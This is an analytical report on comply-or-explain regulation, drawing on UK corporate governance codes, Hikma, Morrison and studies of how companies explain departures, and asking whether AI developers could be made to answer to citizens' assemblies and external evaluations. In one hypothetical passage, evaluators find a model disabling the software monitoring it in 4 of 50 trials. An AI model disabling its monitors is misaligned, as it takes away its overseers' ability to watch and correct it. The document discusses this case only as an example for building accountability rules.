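# Comply-or-explain rules for AI developers: could they make labs answer to citizens' assemblies and external evaluations?

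## What comply-or-explain is and what it would ask of an AI developer

Comply-or-explain regulation requires an organisation either to follow a published standard or to state publicly that it has not and why. It began in Britain in the early 1990s as a rule for companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, and corporate governance is still its main use. The standard there is a governance code, which sets out how a listed company should be run. Each item in the code that a company can follow or depart from is called a provision. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) is the regulator that maintains the British code. By 2012 every member state of the European Union and more than 60 other countries had copied or adapted the original British code, according to an essay by Marco Becht, a professor of corporate governance, in the FRC's *Comply or Explain* (2012).

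The same kind of rule could apply to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer would have to say publicly whether it follows a standard set outside the company and, if not, explain why. The standard could come from a citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot to reflect the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. It could also come from an external evaluation, a test or audit of a model or its developer by people outside the company.

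### A departure at Hikma

Hikma Pharmaceuticals, a drug maker listed in London, lost its chief executive on 15 December 2025. Said Darwazah, already executive chairman, took on the job as well. Under Provision 9 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, as reproduced alongside Ireland's code in Euronext (2024), one person should not be both chair and chief executive. The chair leads the board, which supervises the chief executive, so a person with both jobs largely supervises themselves.

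The code allowed Hikma to do this as long as it explained itself to shareholders, which it did in its *Annual Report 2025*. The board says it departed from Provision 9 and from Provision 19, which sets a norm of nine years for a chair's tenure. It describes the vacancy and argues that the trust Darwazah's family enjoys with officials and business partners in the Middle East and North Africa is worth keeping. As safeguards, the independent directors meet in private after every board meeting, and the senior independent director shares control of the agenda and the minutes. The board also gives an end date of 26 February 2026, when Darwazah was to give up the chair and remain only as chief executive. Victoria Hull, until then the senior independent director, became chair that month, according to Hikma's profile page, *Victoria Hull*.

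Much of this explanation is specific, meaning that it cites circumstances of the organisation that can be checked. A shareholder can confirm the dates and ask Hull whether the private sessions took place. The opposite is boilerplate, standard wording that could appear in any organisation's report. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) gives vague examples, including one from a company whose directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

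Hikma's explanation still has weaknesses. The board cites a vote of 96.6% for Darwazah's re-election, but shareholders cast it in April 2025, nearly eight months before he took the second job. The arrangement was also less unusual than its ten-week length suggests, since he had held both posts from 2014 to 2018 and again in 2022–23. Both objections rest on dates in the annual report, and letting readers test a company's explanation in this way is roughly the purpose of the rule.

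### The Cadbury Report

In May 1991 the FRC, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. The companies Coloroll and Polly Peck had collapsed although their published accounts looked healthy. While the committee was working, the Bank of Credit and Commerce International also failed, and it emerged that the late Robert Maxwell had taken £440 million from his companies' pension funds. Many people feared a heavy-handed response, perhaps even legislation on how boards should work, as Cambridge Judge Business School recounts in *Access the report*.

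The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) set out a short Code of Best Practice and recommended that every listed company state each year whether it complied, with reasons wherever it did not. The committee preferred a voluntary code to a statute because it thought a statute would impose a minimum standard, which boards would be more likely to follow in letter than in spirit. It thought a voluntary code could aim at best practice because a company with a good reason to do something else would be free to do so.

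The committee expected some smaller companies, for example, to struggle to comply at first and told them that they could give their reasons instead. Its members thought the roles of chairman and chief executive should in principle be separate, but even here their code allowed one person to hold both if the board had "a strong and independent element". They wanted no one individual to have "unfettered powers of decision", a phrase that Hikma's board was still using, almost word for word, in 2026.

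If one standard does not fit every company, someone has to judge which exceptions are justified. The committee gave that job to shareholders, who own the company and elect its directors. The annual statement would give them a "ready-made agenda" for their dealings with the board. The committee also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not back the code.

### The five parts of the rule

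Five things have to be in place for such a rule to work, for listed companies or anyone else.

Comply-or-explain needs a standard definite enough for an outsider to tell whether an organisation meets it. The rule on the two top jobs is easy to check, since either one person holds both or two people do. Other provisions are harder to check, so the Cadbury Committee limited the auditors' check to those where compliance could be "objectively verified".

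Some organisation must also have a duty to report against the standard, even if it dislikes the requirements. A British company takes on this duty when it lists on the London stock market to raise money.

A company must state any departure from a provision and justify it, and it can fail at either. The FRC has found companies that reported full compliance when they had departed from one. According to the FRC, a good explanation gives the background and a convincing rationale, covers any risks and what the company is doing about them, and indicates when the company intends to comply. The explanation as a whole should also be understandable and persuasive.

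Someone must also be able to judge the reasons. They need access to the explanation, enough knowledge of the organisation to question what it says, and time. A pension fund that knows Hikma's business can form a view on whether Darwazah's contacts are worth the concentration of power, but a member of the public probably cannot.

Finally, bad reasons must have a consequence. In Britain, a company that gives no reasons breaks the listing rules and answers to a regulator, but one that gives poor reasons answers only to its shareholders, who can question the board, vote against directors or sell their shares. In the questions and answers that accompany its *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), the FRC leaves investors to decide whether an explanation is satisfactory and tells them to hold directors to account where it is weak.

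### Binding rules, pledges and plain disclosure

The Hikma case would have gone differently under other kinds of rule. A binding rule would have barred Darwazah from holding both jobs, however good the board's reasons were. Under a voluntary pledge, Hikma could have promised to keep the jobs separate and then dropped the promise without announcing it. If the rule had required only disclosure, shareholders would have learned that Darwazah was both chair and chief executive, but they would have had to work out for themselves whether that was unusual and why the board had allowed it.

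Under comply-or-explain, the duty to report can be law even when the standard is not. In 1992 the London Stock Exchange intended to make the annual statement a condition of listing and to enforce it like any other, with public censure if necessary. The duty is now in the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial markets. *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* requires a listed company to state whether it complied with all relevant provisions of the code throughout the year and, if it did not, which ones it departed from, for how long and why. The FRC describes the code itself as "not a rulebook". A board can therefore combine the jobs of chair and chief executive without breaking a rule, but it breaks one if it leaves this out of the annual report.

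The legal duty does little to control the quality of what companies write. The FCA requires auditors to review only the parts of the statement on Provision 6 and Provisions 24 to 29, so the listing rules did not require anyone outside Hikma to check its account of Provision 9 before publication.

### Assemblies and evaluations as the standard

Citizens' assemblies produce value judgements and priorities. After hearing the evidence, their members can decide how much risk the public should bear for faster medical research, or whether companies should sell AI companions to children. Technical knowledge informs such questions without settling them. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes broad proposals from a day-long event, covering AI skills, national infrastructure, the governance of health data and democratic oversight. The organisers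 called the event a stakeholder assembly, which differs from a body drawn by lot, and addressed the proposals to the Scottish and UK governments. A rule for developers would need recommendations that a company can carry out.

It would also need recommendations specific enough that readers can tell when a company has rejected them, such as "Do not offer companion chatbots to under-16s". A developer that offered them anyway would have to defend the choice, perhaps with figures on how well its age checks perform, and readers could look for flaws in those figures. A provision like "AI should benefit everyone" would be useless, because no developer would ever have to admit to departing from it.

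External evaluations produce findings, such as that a model completed a certain task under certain conditions or that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. Findings alone don't set a standard, because they leave open what the developer should do. Evaluators can set one by adding recommendations, or the developer can commit to a threshold in advance, for instance in its safety framework. Some AI laws already require these frameworks, in which a developer publishes the severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

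In a hypothetical case, outside evaluators find that a new model disables the software monitoring it in 4 of 50 trials. They recommend that the developer delay the release until the model completes a repeat test without doing this, but the developer releases it anyway. Under comply-or-explain, the developer would have to name the recommendation, state that it had not followed it, and give its reasons. It might argue that the model had permissions in the trials that no customer's copy will have, and promise to run the repeat test by March. The evaluators could check the claim about permissions immediately, if they had access, and could check in April whether the developer had run the test.

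Assemblies and evaluations could also be combined, with an assembly deciding what level of risk is tolerable and evaluators measuring whether a model exceeds it. Someone would still have to translate the residents' judgement into a number or a test, and a developer doing this alone could do it in its own favour.

### Bound to answer

Some campaigners want governments to have a duty to obey a citizens' assembly. A small UK petition, listed on Parallel Parliament as *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, called for a national assembly and said the government "must enact all recommendations". It closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures. A comply-or-explain rule creates only a duty to answer. If such a rule makes an assembly's or an evaluator's recommendations "binding" on a developer, the developer must publish its decision on them, with reasons, but remains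 free to refuse them.

There are decent arguments for requiring developers only to respond to recommendations and test results, not to obey them. Assembly members are unelected and may not have foreseen the product to which a developer later applies their recommendations. Evaluators sometimes get a test wrong. A duty to obey would also give a developer a strong reason to fight over who sits on the assembly and which evaluators see the model. It would have less to lose by letting them in if it only had to respond.

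However, the Cadbury Committee's 1992 reasoning only partly applies to AI developers. The committee could let shareholders judge departures from its code because shareholders lose money when a board runs a company badly and can vote the directors out. Many of the people an unsafe model could harm own no shares in its developer, and shareholders may welcome a departure that brings a product out sooner. Developers may also have more grounds for secrecy. The committee asked companies to be open only "within the limits set by their competitive position", and an AI developer could cite security as well as competition.

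The committee also rejected a proposal for shareholders' committees because it had seen no evidence that they could be both truly representative and able to keep in touch with shareholders at large. A citizens' assembly has a better claim to be representative, because its members are chosen by lottery. But it cannot vote at a company's general meeting, and it may have disbanded by the time the developer replies.

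Even where readers and penalties exist, an explanation can inform outsiders without changing what the organisation does, or the reverse, and both have happened in Britain. In 1992 one person commonly served as both chairman and chief executive. Twenty years later Baroness Hogg, then chairman of the FRC, called this "highly unusual" and credited the code. The FRC runs the code, and she offered no comparison with what would have happened without it. But if she was right, the code changed conduct without telling outsiders much, since a company that splits the roles has nothing to explain. Becht's essay in the same volume suggests that companies comply to avoid the embarrassment of explaining. He thought this had gone far enough to threaten useful variety among companies, and proposed dropping "comply" and keeping only "explain". At Hikma, by contrast, shareholders knew who the chairman was and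 kept the arrangement in place by re-electing him for years.

A rule for AI developers therefore raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is when outsiders learn something from the explanations that they could not otherwise have known. The second is when having to explain makes an organisation behave differently.

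## How UK companies explain departures from the governance code

The UK Corporate Governance Code contains principles, which are broad statements of good governance that every listed company must apply, and provisions, which a company can depart from if it explains why. Under Principle F, as quoted in the FRC's March 2026 guidance, a chair should "demonstrate objective judgement throughout their tenure". The nine-year norm in Provision 19 is one way to protect that judgement. A company can keep a chair for twelve years if it gives reasons, but it must still show that the chair is objective.

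The FCA's listing rules require a company to list its departures from the code's provisions and to describe how it has applied the principles, in enough detail for shareholders to evaluate what it did. Under the new Principle C, which took effect in January 2025, a board that reports a departure "should provide a clear explanation", according to the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes*.

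### What 245 companies wrote

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005), from the London School of Economics, is an early, large study of what companies write when they depart from the governance code. It covers the 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of London's largest listed companies, at the end of 2003. It leaves out financial companies because other regulation also shapes how they are run. It uses the companies' annual reports from December 1998 to June 2004, when the Combined Code, as the code was then called, was in force.

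The researchers checked six years of reports from 245 companies against eight provisions. Some reports were unavailable and some companies had not yet listed, so the sample covered 1,286 of a possible 1,470 company-years and produced 10,288 observations. The provisions covered the split between the roles of chairman and chief executive, the length of directors' contracts, and the make-up of the board and its committees. Several concerned non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not manage the company.

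Companies complied in 8,712 cases, or 84.7%. The compliance rate rose from 76.7% in 1998 to 91.4% in 2004, with the largest gains on two provisions that the Cadbury Committee's code had omitted or set less strictly. The share of companies with directors' notice periods of a year or less rose from 35% to 80%. The share with a senior independent director, a non-executive who hears concerns that people would rather not raise with the chairman, rose from 57% to 92%.

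That left 1,576 departures. Companies gave no explanation for about 17% of them, which broke the code's one firm requirement. The researchers classed the remaining explanations as specific if they included facts about the company that a reader could verify, and as general if they didn't.

Two companies explained differently why they had no senior independent director. BBA wrote in 1998 that it had appointed three new non-executives in the past year and wanted to let the board settle before choosing a senior independent director. A shareholder could check the appointments and ask again a year later. Reuters wrote in 1999 that it considered such an appointment "to be unnecessary at present", an explanation that was not specific to the company or the year.

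Faure-Grimaud and colleagues did not judge whether a reason made business sense, and they accept that their count of good explanations is therefore optimistic. For example, they count BBA's explanation as specific, although one could argue that a board with three newcomers needs a senior independent director more than most.

Their rule of thumb is that about 90 of every 100 company-years comply with any one provision. Of the ten departures, two have no explanation, six have a poor one and two have a good one. Each annual report covers all eight provisions, so a shareholder who read 100 reports would find roughly 16 good explanations, 48 poor ones and 16 unexplained departures. The 90 figure is close to the compliance rate at the end of the period. At the average rate for all six years, there would be about 15 departures per 100 company-years, two or three of them unexplained.

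Individual companies rarely improved their explanations. Most kept giving the same type until they complied in full. The share of specific explanations rose after early 2001, but companies with poor explanations were also switching to compliance faster than those with good ones, which raised the average quality among the companies that remained. Companies that stopped complying usually gave no reason, and only one in the sample gave a specific, checkable reason that was more than temporary. The researchers concluded that companies were making a basic choice about whether to comply, rather than adjusting their governance as circumstances changed.

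### A test for making a provision mandatory

Allowing exceptions to a rule is useful if some companies have good reasons to use them, but a drawback is that others may use them for no reason. To compare the two, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues divided the number of specific explanations for departing from each provision by the number of departures with no explanation. A high ratio suggests that companies are using the flexibility as the code intends. A ratio below one means that companies gave no explanation more often than they gave one that could be checked, and a binding rule might work better.

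Companies explained their departures from the senior independent director provision well. They gave specific reasons for more than 40% of departures, general reasons for 45% and no reason for less than 15%, so the ratio of specific reasons to no reason was at least 2.7. They did badly on the provision on remuneration committees, which set directors' pay, giving no reason for more than a quarter of departures and a specific one for only about a fifth. The ratio was also below one for two provisions on the number and independence of non-executives. Since 98% and 95% of companies already followed those two, the researchers thought little would be lost by making them compulsory.

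The ratio has several weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. A company may have a good reason and fail to write it down, although it is hard to see why it would. Some specific explanations may be hollow. A binding rule could also include known exceptions, such as a grace period after a director resigns, so it would not penalise many of the companies that now explain themselves well. The ratio also ignores general explanations, the largest group. A provision with two specific explanations, one silence and 97 general explanations would score two.

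Even so, after a few years of reports, a regulator could apply the ratio to a standard for AI developers and consider making mandatory the items that companies ignored without giving reasons. There would be far fewer companies to count, so one developer's failure to give reasons could decide the result.

### Seven measures of quality

A specific explanation can still be hard to find or hard to read. Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, assessed explanations on seven characteristics:

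- location, meaning where in the annual report the explanation appears
- comprehensiveness, meaning whether the company names the provision and describes the departure
- originality, meaning whether the wording is the company's own
- length
- complexity, which covers readability and use of the passive voice
- specificity
- attestation, meaning whether the auditor commented

They applied these to FTSE 350 companies, excluding investment trusts, in 2004/5, the first year of a heavily revised code, and again in 2011/12. The table gives their main results.

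| Shrives and Brennan's measure | 2004/5 | 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting at least one departure | 75% | 47% |
| Departing companies with explanations at the start of the governance report | 54% | 63% |
| Departing companies that put the provision's number beside the description | 36% | 58% |
| Average length of an explanation | 74 words | 87 words |
| Average readability (Flesch score, where 60 or more is standard English) | 22.7 | 23.3 |
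| Specific explanations | 45% | 40% |
| General explanations | 25% | 33% |
| Missing or inadequate explanations | 30% | 27% |

Companies improved where it took little effort, by putting explanations where readers would look, labelling them and writing more. But the explanations were about as hard to read as before, and a smaller share of them were specific overall. Among the 100 largest companies, the specific share rose from 39% to 51%, though the rise was not statistically significant. Among the next 250, it fell from 47% to 35%, a statistically significant drop. Shrives and Brennan suggest that the largest companies took more care because more people were watching them.

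Researchers checked 32 explanations for combining the roles of chairman and chief executive for copying, using Turnitin, the software universities use to detect plagiarism. Where a company's text partly matched another company's, both had usually borrowed from the code itself. The researchers found more evidence of companies reusing their own explanations from year to year. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton found the same when it reviewed 296 annual reports. According to FM magazine's *Corporate governance improves slowly in the UK, research shows* (2012), 73 companies had departed from the code two years running, and two-thirds of them had not changed their explanations.

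A company may have good reason to repeat last year's explanation, for example if a founder's family still owns much of the company and still wants one of its members as chair. But a company that said last year that it was looking for a new director should have something to add. In its 2021 guidance, the FRC told companies that they must explain an indefinite departure each year and not rely on an earlier explanation.

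Shrives and Brennan found no auditor in either period who had raised a concern about a company's compliance with the code. Auditors had to review disclosure on only nine provisions, and did not have to assess companies' reasons for departing from them. But one of the nine, on the make-up of the audit committee, was the provision companies departed from second most often in both periods. Some auditors referred to an out-of-date version of the code.

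Shrives and Brennan recommended a simple table at the front of the governance report. For each departure, it would list the provision, a summary of it, the company's reason for departing, how its alternative still ensures good governance, and whether it plans to comply later. They also wanted auditors or the FRC to check only that every part was there. Omissions are easier to spot in a table than in prose, and the checkers would not have to judge whether a reason was good.

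The share of good explanations depends heavily on how strictly researchers define "good". Faure-Grimaud and colleagues put it at about a fifth for most provisions. Shrives and Brennan, who counted details such as directors' names and years of service, found 45% at almost the same time, though under a newer code and across more provisions. The FRC looks for more than checkable facts. In the sample of 100 companies behind its 2021 guidance, it found 74 departures and only four explanations that it considered high quality. Sixteen of those companies had departed from Provision 9, on the chair's independence and the split between chair and chief executive, and none explained it satisfactorily.

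### The fall in reported departures, and the rise in 2026

The FRC has monitored reporting through random samples of 100 companies since it revised the code in 2018. In the 2022 sample, 73 companies disclosed a departure from at least one provision. The number fell to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025).

Much of the drop probably comes from a single provision. Provision 38, new in the 2018 code, asks companies to align executives' pension contributions with those of the rest of the workforce. Many executives had contracts that promised them more, so companies could not comply at once. In the sample behind the FRC's 2021 guidance, most companies had not aligned pensions for all their directors, and many gave no date for doing so. By 2025 only three companies in the sample departed from Provision 38. None of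 the other provisions that companies most often departed from had enough departures to account for a fall of 35 companies in one year. The FRC charts six of them for 2023 to 2025, and none had more than 12 departures in any year.

Grant Thornton's own count also shows fewer departures, though the decline is less steep. The firm found that 49% of the FTSE 350 companies it reviewed in 2012 had departed from the code. *FTSE 350 Boards Embrace Governance as Compliance Levels Climb* puts the figure at 31% in 2025, based on 216 reports, down from 35% the year before. The firm says the alignment of executive and employee pensions is "now almost universal".

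Grant Thornton reports that 6% gave good explanations and 23% gave strong ones, but it is unclear whether these are shares of the departing companies or of all companies. The wording suggests the former, which would mean that fewer than a third of departing companies explained themselves well. But the two figures add up to 29%, close to the 31% of companies that departed from the code, so they may be shares of all companies. In that case, almost every departing company explained itself well.

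The fall then reversed. The FRC's first review of reporting against the 2024 code, published in November 2026, found that 39 of the 100 companies had departed from at least one provision. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's tenure and annual reviews of the board's performance, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). Smaller companies departed slightly more often than others.

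The samples are small, so the change from 28 to 25 could easily be chance. The rise from 25 to 39 is probably real, though its size is uncertain. If companies' behaviour had not changed, a gap that large would appear about one time in thirty. The FRC's latest guidance probably caused little of the rise, because it came out in mid-March 2026, when many companies with December year-ends had already written their reports.

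### Departures that companies did not report

All these counts depend on what companies admit. The FRC reported false claims of full compliance in its 2021 and 2026 guidance. One company in the earlier sample did not acknowledge a departure from Provision 19, even though its chair had been on the board for more than 20 years.

That company could hardly have overlooked the problem, but others may have made honest mistakes because some provisions have many parts. Provision 41, on the work of the committee that sets executive pay, has seven, including a description of how the company has engaged with its workforce on the subject. The FRC found that some companies had omitted this description and still claimed to comply. Other companies had no policy requiring directors to keep shares after they leave, which is part of Provision 36. Some of them promised to consider one when they next revised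 their pay policy, but did not report a departure in the meantime.

An explanation is useful only if the company admits that it departed from the code. The FRC found these cases by comparing companies' claims with the rest of their annual reports, which it could do because the evidence was in the same document. An outsider would find it much harder to discover that an AI developer had skipped part of a safety test, unless the developer had to publish the test record or let someone inspect it.

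### Five criteria for a good explanation

The March 2026 guidance gives detail on the FRC's five criteria for a good explanation: background, rationale, risks, timing and clarity. A company should name the provision it has departed from and say what it is doing instead. If it keeps its chair beyond nine years, it should also give the criteria it used to decide. One risk the FRC mentions is that control may pass to a small group if independent directors leave. A company should say whether the departure is temporary or indefinite.

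A reader can see immediately whether a company has given a date or mentioned a risk, but has to judge whether its rationale is convincing.

The FRC's 2025 review applies the criteria to Provision 21, under which someone from outside the company should help review the board's performance at least every three years. The FRC paraphrases a weak explanation, in which a company said it had used an anonymous internal questionnaire and considered this sufficient. The reader does not learn when an outsider last reviewed the board, why none did so this year, or whether one will next year.

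In the FRC's stronger example, the outside review had been due in 2021. The company said the review would have been of limited benefit because so many directors had changed over three years. It had run internal reviews in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with the help of a third-party survey, and would decide in 2025 how to proceed. This explanation is far more informative. Its details, including the dates, let a critical reader object that the review was at least three years late, that the company had not promised to hold one, and that a board with many new members might particularly benefit from an outsider's view.

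The FRC has become more relaxed about its criteria. In 2021 it listed the same five and said it expected companies to address all of them. In 2026 it calls them "a helpful checklist" and leaves companies to decide how far to address each one. The 2026 guidance's examples of vague explanations for departing from Provision 9 also appeared in the 2021 edition, one of them with the date December 2019, so they show little about how companies write today.

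### Better governance or box-ticking

The long fall in departures could mean that companies were better run, or that boards were following the code only on paper to avoid having to explain themselves.

There is good evidence that companies changed their conduct on some provisions. Executives' pension contributions fell to the level of other employees', and directors' notice periods shortened. These changes are written into contracts and cost individual directors money. The counts cannot show how many companies would have made them without the code, but a company cannot bring pension rates into line through careful wording alone.

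The FRC has long worried about box-ticking. In 2026 it complained that some had turned a flexible framework into "a compliance exercise", and said that an explanation is evidence of better governance than box-ticking. Shrives and Brennan had similarly warned a decade earlier that companies might come to feel they could no longer explain instead of complying, and might comply even where the provision did not suit them.

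In their figures, the number of departures with a specific explanation fell by 57% between 2004/5 and 2011/12, from 194 to 84. The number with any other explanation, or none, fell by 49%, from 244 to 124. Companies with a checkable reason therefore gave up their departures at least as readily as companies without one, which fits the idea that they felt pressure to comply whatever their reasons. If companies had been giving up only the departures they could not justify, the remaining explanations should have become more specific. This rough comparison is not conclusive, because 2004/5 was the first year of a revised code, and many companies may then have had a specific but temporary reason, such as a search for new directors, that had expired by 2011.

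For some provisions, a company's reason for complying hardly matters. A company that matches its executives' pension rates to its workforce's has achieved the provision's purpose, even if it only wanted to tick the box. But a company can pay for an outside review of its board, report full compliance and ignore the findings. A standard for AI developers would probably contain both kinds of provision. If a developer publishes its test results, outsiders can read them whatever its motives, but it could hold a review of its safety practices purely for show.

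The rise in 2026 could mean that boards are becoming less afraid to depart from the code. Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, said companies were "making active use" of the code's flexibility. Some of the 39 companies may also have reported departures they would previously have left out. But the FRC still found that the quality of explanations was inconsistent and that boards too often reported what they had discussed or decided without saying what had changed as a result.

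## How investors enforce the UK code

The UK code leaves it to shareholders to punish a poor explanation by questioning the board, voting against it or selling their shares. This investor enforcement works only if investors read a company's explanation, judge it and then act, and each step takes time or money.

### What each step costs

An investor can read one explanation in a few minutes, but a large fund may hold shares in hundreds of companies, and judging an explanation takes longer than reading it. To judge whether Hikma was right to let Said Darwazah be both chair and chief executive, an investor has to find out how much business depends on his contacts, and the annual report contains only the board's assertion about that.

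Questioning a board takes preparation and meetings. The Investment Association is the trade body for British fund managers, and its 250 members manage £11.1 trillion. Its *Virtually enabled shareholder meetings* (2026) reports that big institutions have not usually attended annual meetings, though they value them as a place to raise a concern in public.

Voting takes little effort once an investor has decided how to vote, but shareholders do not vote on a company's explanation for departing from the code. They vote on resolutions, such as whether to re-elect the chair, and a vote against the chair could reflect many different complaints.

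The investors with the least influence can sell their shares most easily. Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, points out that a small shareholder can simply leave, while a large one may have investment policies or contracts that rule out a sale, or may lose heavily by selling a big block of shares. Voting, by contrast, achieves little for a shareholder who is neither large nor able to assemble a coalition.

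Even a fairly large shareholder has little reason to pay for any of this. Suppose a fund owns 1% of a company worth £2 billion, a stake of £20 million. It spends £50,000 of staff time persuading the board to appoint an independent chair, and the company's value rises by 0.1%, or £2 million. The fund's share of the gain is £20,000, so it loses £30,000, while the other shareholders gain £1.98 million without paying anything.

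This is the free-rider problem. A holder of 1% breaks even only if the company gains 100 times what the holder spends. The fund's manager has even less to gain, because the gain belongs to the fund's clients. A manager who charges 0.5% a year would earn an extra £100 a year from the £20,000. Rival funds that hold the same shares gain as much without doing anything, so the effort does not improve the manager's ranking.

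With a 25% stake in the same company, the fund would have gained £500,000 for the £50,000 it spent. Some investors buy large stakes for this reason. One of them, Saba, recently removed the boards of two British investment trusts, according to Glass Lewis' *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (2026). But campaigns like this are too expensive for a dispute over one weak paragraph in an annual report.

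None of these sums includes effects on people outside the company. If a better board would have made the company's products safer for the public, the fund would count that benefit only as far as it raised the share price.

### What poor explanations cost investors

If investors read explanations closely, share prices should quickly reflect them. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues tested this in their study of 245 companies. For each year they formed two imaginary portfolios, one of companies that complied in full or gave specific explanations for their departures, and one of companies that gave general explanations or none. The first portfolio returned on average 5% a year more than the second.

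That raw gap could reflect the types of company in each portfolio, since small companies, for example, tend to earn different returns from large ones. Two of the researchers, Sridhar Arcot and Valentina Bruno, therefore repeated the comparison among companies with similar sizes and ratios of book value to market value. The gap widened to more than 12% a year and was statistically significant.

Companies that departed from the code and gave specific reasons earned about as much as those that complied. Only companies with poor explanations, or none, did worse. Taken as a whole, the companies that departed did not earn significantly less than those that complied, so compliance alone did not produce the gap.

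The researchers thought that a poor explanation was a sign of a poorly run company, and that most investors had missed it. If investors know that a company is badly run, they pay less for its shares, and anyone who buys at the lower price can expect a normal return. Returns that stay low year after year suggest that bad news keeps surprising investors. Investors who had noticed the pattern could have bought the first portfolio and sold the second, which would have closed the gap in returns. The 12% gap suggested that few were doing so.

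The researchers say in a footnote that they did not control for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising and of shares that have fallen to keep falling. They thought the two groups probably differed in momentum, so it may account for some of the 12%, rather than the explanations.

The sample raises other doubts. More than 90% of the companies departed from at least one provision in 1998, so the first portfolio may have been small enough in the early years for a few companies to swing its returns. The sample also includes only companies that were in the FTSE 350 at the end of 2003. It leaves out companies that had collapsed or shrunk out of the index by then, which could have made the gap look larger or smaller than it was. The results are reasonable evidence that explanations contained information investors were not using, but 12% is a poor estimate of what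 that information was worth. The results also give a company no reason to expect a higher return from writing better explanations.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues were unconvinced that investors ignored published explanations because they had heard better ones in private. A company with a good explanation could publish it at almost no extra cost, and telling some shareholders but not others carries legal risks. They also quoted a November 2005 letter to the *Financial Times* in which Richard Hopper, chairman of the publisher Informa, complained that some shareholder organisations at best ignored explanations and at worst criticised companies for leaving a box unticked.

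### Morrison's departures and its profit warnings

The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues studied. Morrison disclosed in its 2004 report that it had no non-executive directors, no audit committee and no formal remuneration committee. The chairman and the managing directors considered executives' pay themselves. The report's only comment on the lack of non-executives was that the directors were "mindful of the provisions" and regularly reviewed the situation.

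Shareholders apparently did not object while Morrison was doing well. In 2004 it took over its rival Safeway, and in July it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Three more followed in quick succession. Over the next year its shares did almost 40% worse than the FTSE 100.

Shareholders now pressed for change. In March 2005 Morrison appointed its first non-executive director, David Jones. The pressure grew in May, when the company told its annual meeting that it could not forecast its financial position for the coming year. Three more non-executives joined in July and another in September. The chief executive, Bob Stott, resigned, and Sir Ken Morrison gave up his operational responsibilities.

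The departures from the code had been public all along, so disclosure had worked. But shareholders acted only after they had lost money, and they then secured compliance rather than a better explanation. Independent directors might have asked hard questions about the Safeway takeover before it happened, but by March 2005 they could only help deal with the consequences.

Morrison is weak evidence about other companies, because it is a single case that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues chose to illustrate a pattern they already believed in. Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li reached a similar view in a 2006 article on market discipline, which Keay cites. They concluded that investors tended to tolerate departures from the code while a company performed well. Such investors rely on the share price instead of judging the explanation. This saves effort but gives no early warning of the problems that good governance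 is meant to prevent. A fast-growing AI developer could expect the same tolerance until something went wrong.

### Proxy advisers

Many investors pay companies called proxy advisers, such as ISS and Glass Lewis, to study the resolutions for shareholder meetings and recommend how to vote. An adviser reads each annual report once and sells its conclusions to many clients, so no single investor bears the whole cost.

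An adviser covering thousands of resolutions in a few months needs rules that its analysts can apply quickly and consistently, such as "Oppose a chair who has served more than nine years." A rule like "Oppose the chair unless the board's reasons are good" takes longer to apply, and two analysts may disagree. A company can be fairly sure that complying will satisfy the adviser, but it cannot know how an analyst will judge its reasons for not complying. A cautious board may therefore comply even if most analysts are fair.

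ISS denies that it applies its rules so rigidly. ISS's *The FRC expects comply or explain disclosures to be "cogent" and "high-quality"* (2024) describes the firm's British guidelines as a "policy-based approach" but says its recommendations often depend on how cogent a company's explanation is. The article also notes that some companies had told the FRC they feared explaining a departure would bring votes against them.

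In March 2026 the FRC said that companies, investors and their advisers had come to regard departures from the code with suspicion. It said that, as a result, companies were declaring full compliance even where another arrangement would have served their shareholders better. It therefore wrote its new guidance partly for investors and proxy advisers.

Companies on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller growing companies, must choose a governance code and comply with it or explain. In June 2026 the exchange's owner consulted on dropping that requirement, suggesting that companies felt compelled to comply and were not using the flexibility. Under the plan, according to the UK government's *Modernising corporate reporting*, AIM companies would instead disclose their approach to five matters, including board make-up, pay and risk controls.

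Recent recommendations by Glass Lewis suggest that advisers do make exceptions. About 80 companies in the FTSE 250 (the 250 companies ranked below the largest 100), or a third of the index, missed a target of 40% women on their boards by the end of 2025. Glass Lewis recommended votes against directors on these grounds in only 18 cases. Good explanations may not be the reason it made exceptions for the others, as some may have qualified for an exemption or come close enough to the target.

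Good reasons did less to help companies that wanted unusual pay schemes. In 2026, eight FTSE 350 companies proposed hybrid plans, which combine shares that depend on performance with shares that mostly do not. Glass Lewis thought several of them had a compelling strategic rationale and a structure broadly in line with the Investment Association's guidance. Most of the proposals still received less than 80% support. Investors may have read the reasons and disagreed, or disliked any departure from the usual structure. Either way, a board considering an unusual plan would notice the result.

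### How often shareholders rebel

Shareholders in Britain rarely defeat a resolution the board recommends, so investors and regulators pay attention to large dissenting minorities. Under Provision 4 of the governance code, if 20% or more of votes go against such a resolution, the company should explain how it will consult shareholders and later report what it did. A minority too small to defeat the board can therefore make it respond, although the board may instead depart from Provision 4 and explain why.

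Equiniti's *The Public Register Is Gone; Shareholder Dissent Remains* (2026) counts about 3,800 resolutions at British companies between January and May 2026. Only 52, or 1.4%, received less than 80% support. Equiniti advises companies on winning votes, so it has an interest in making boards take dissent seriously, but its figures show that dissent was rare.

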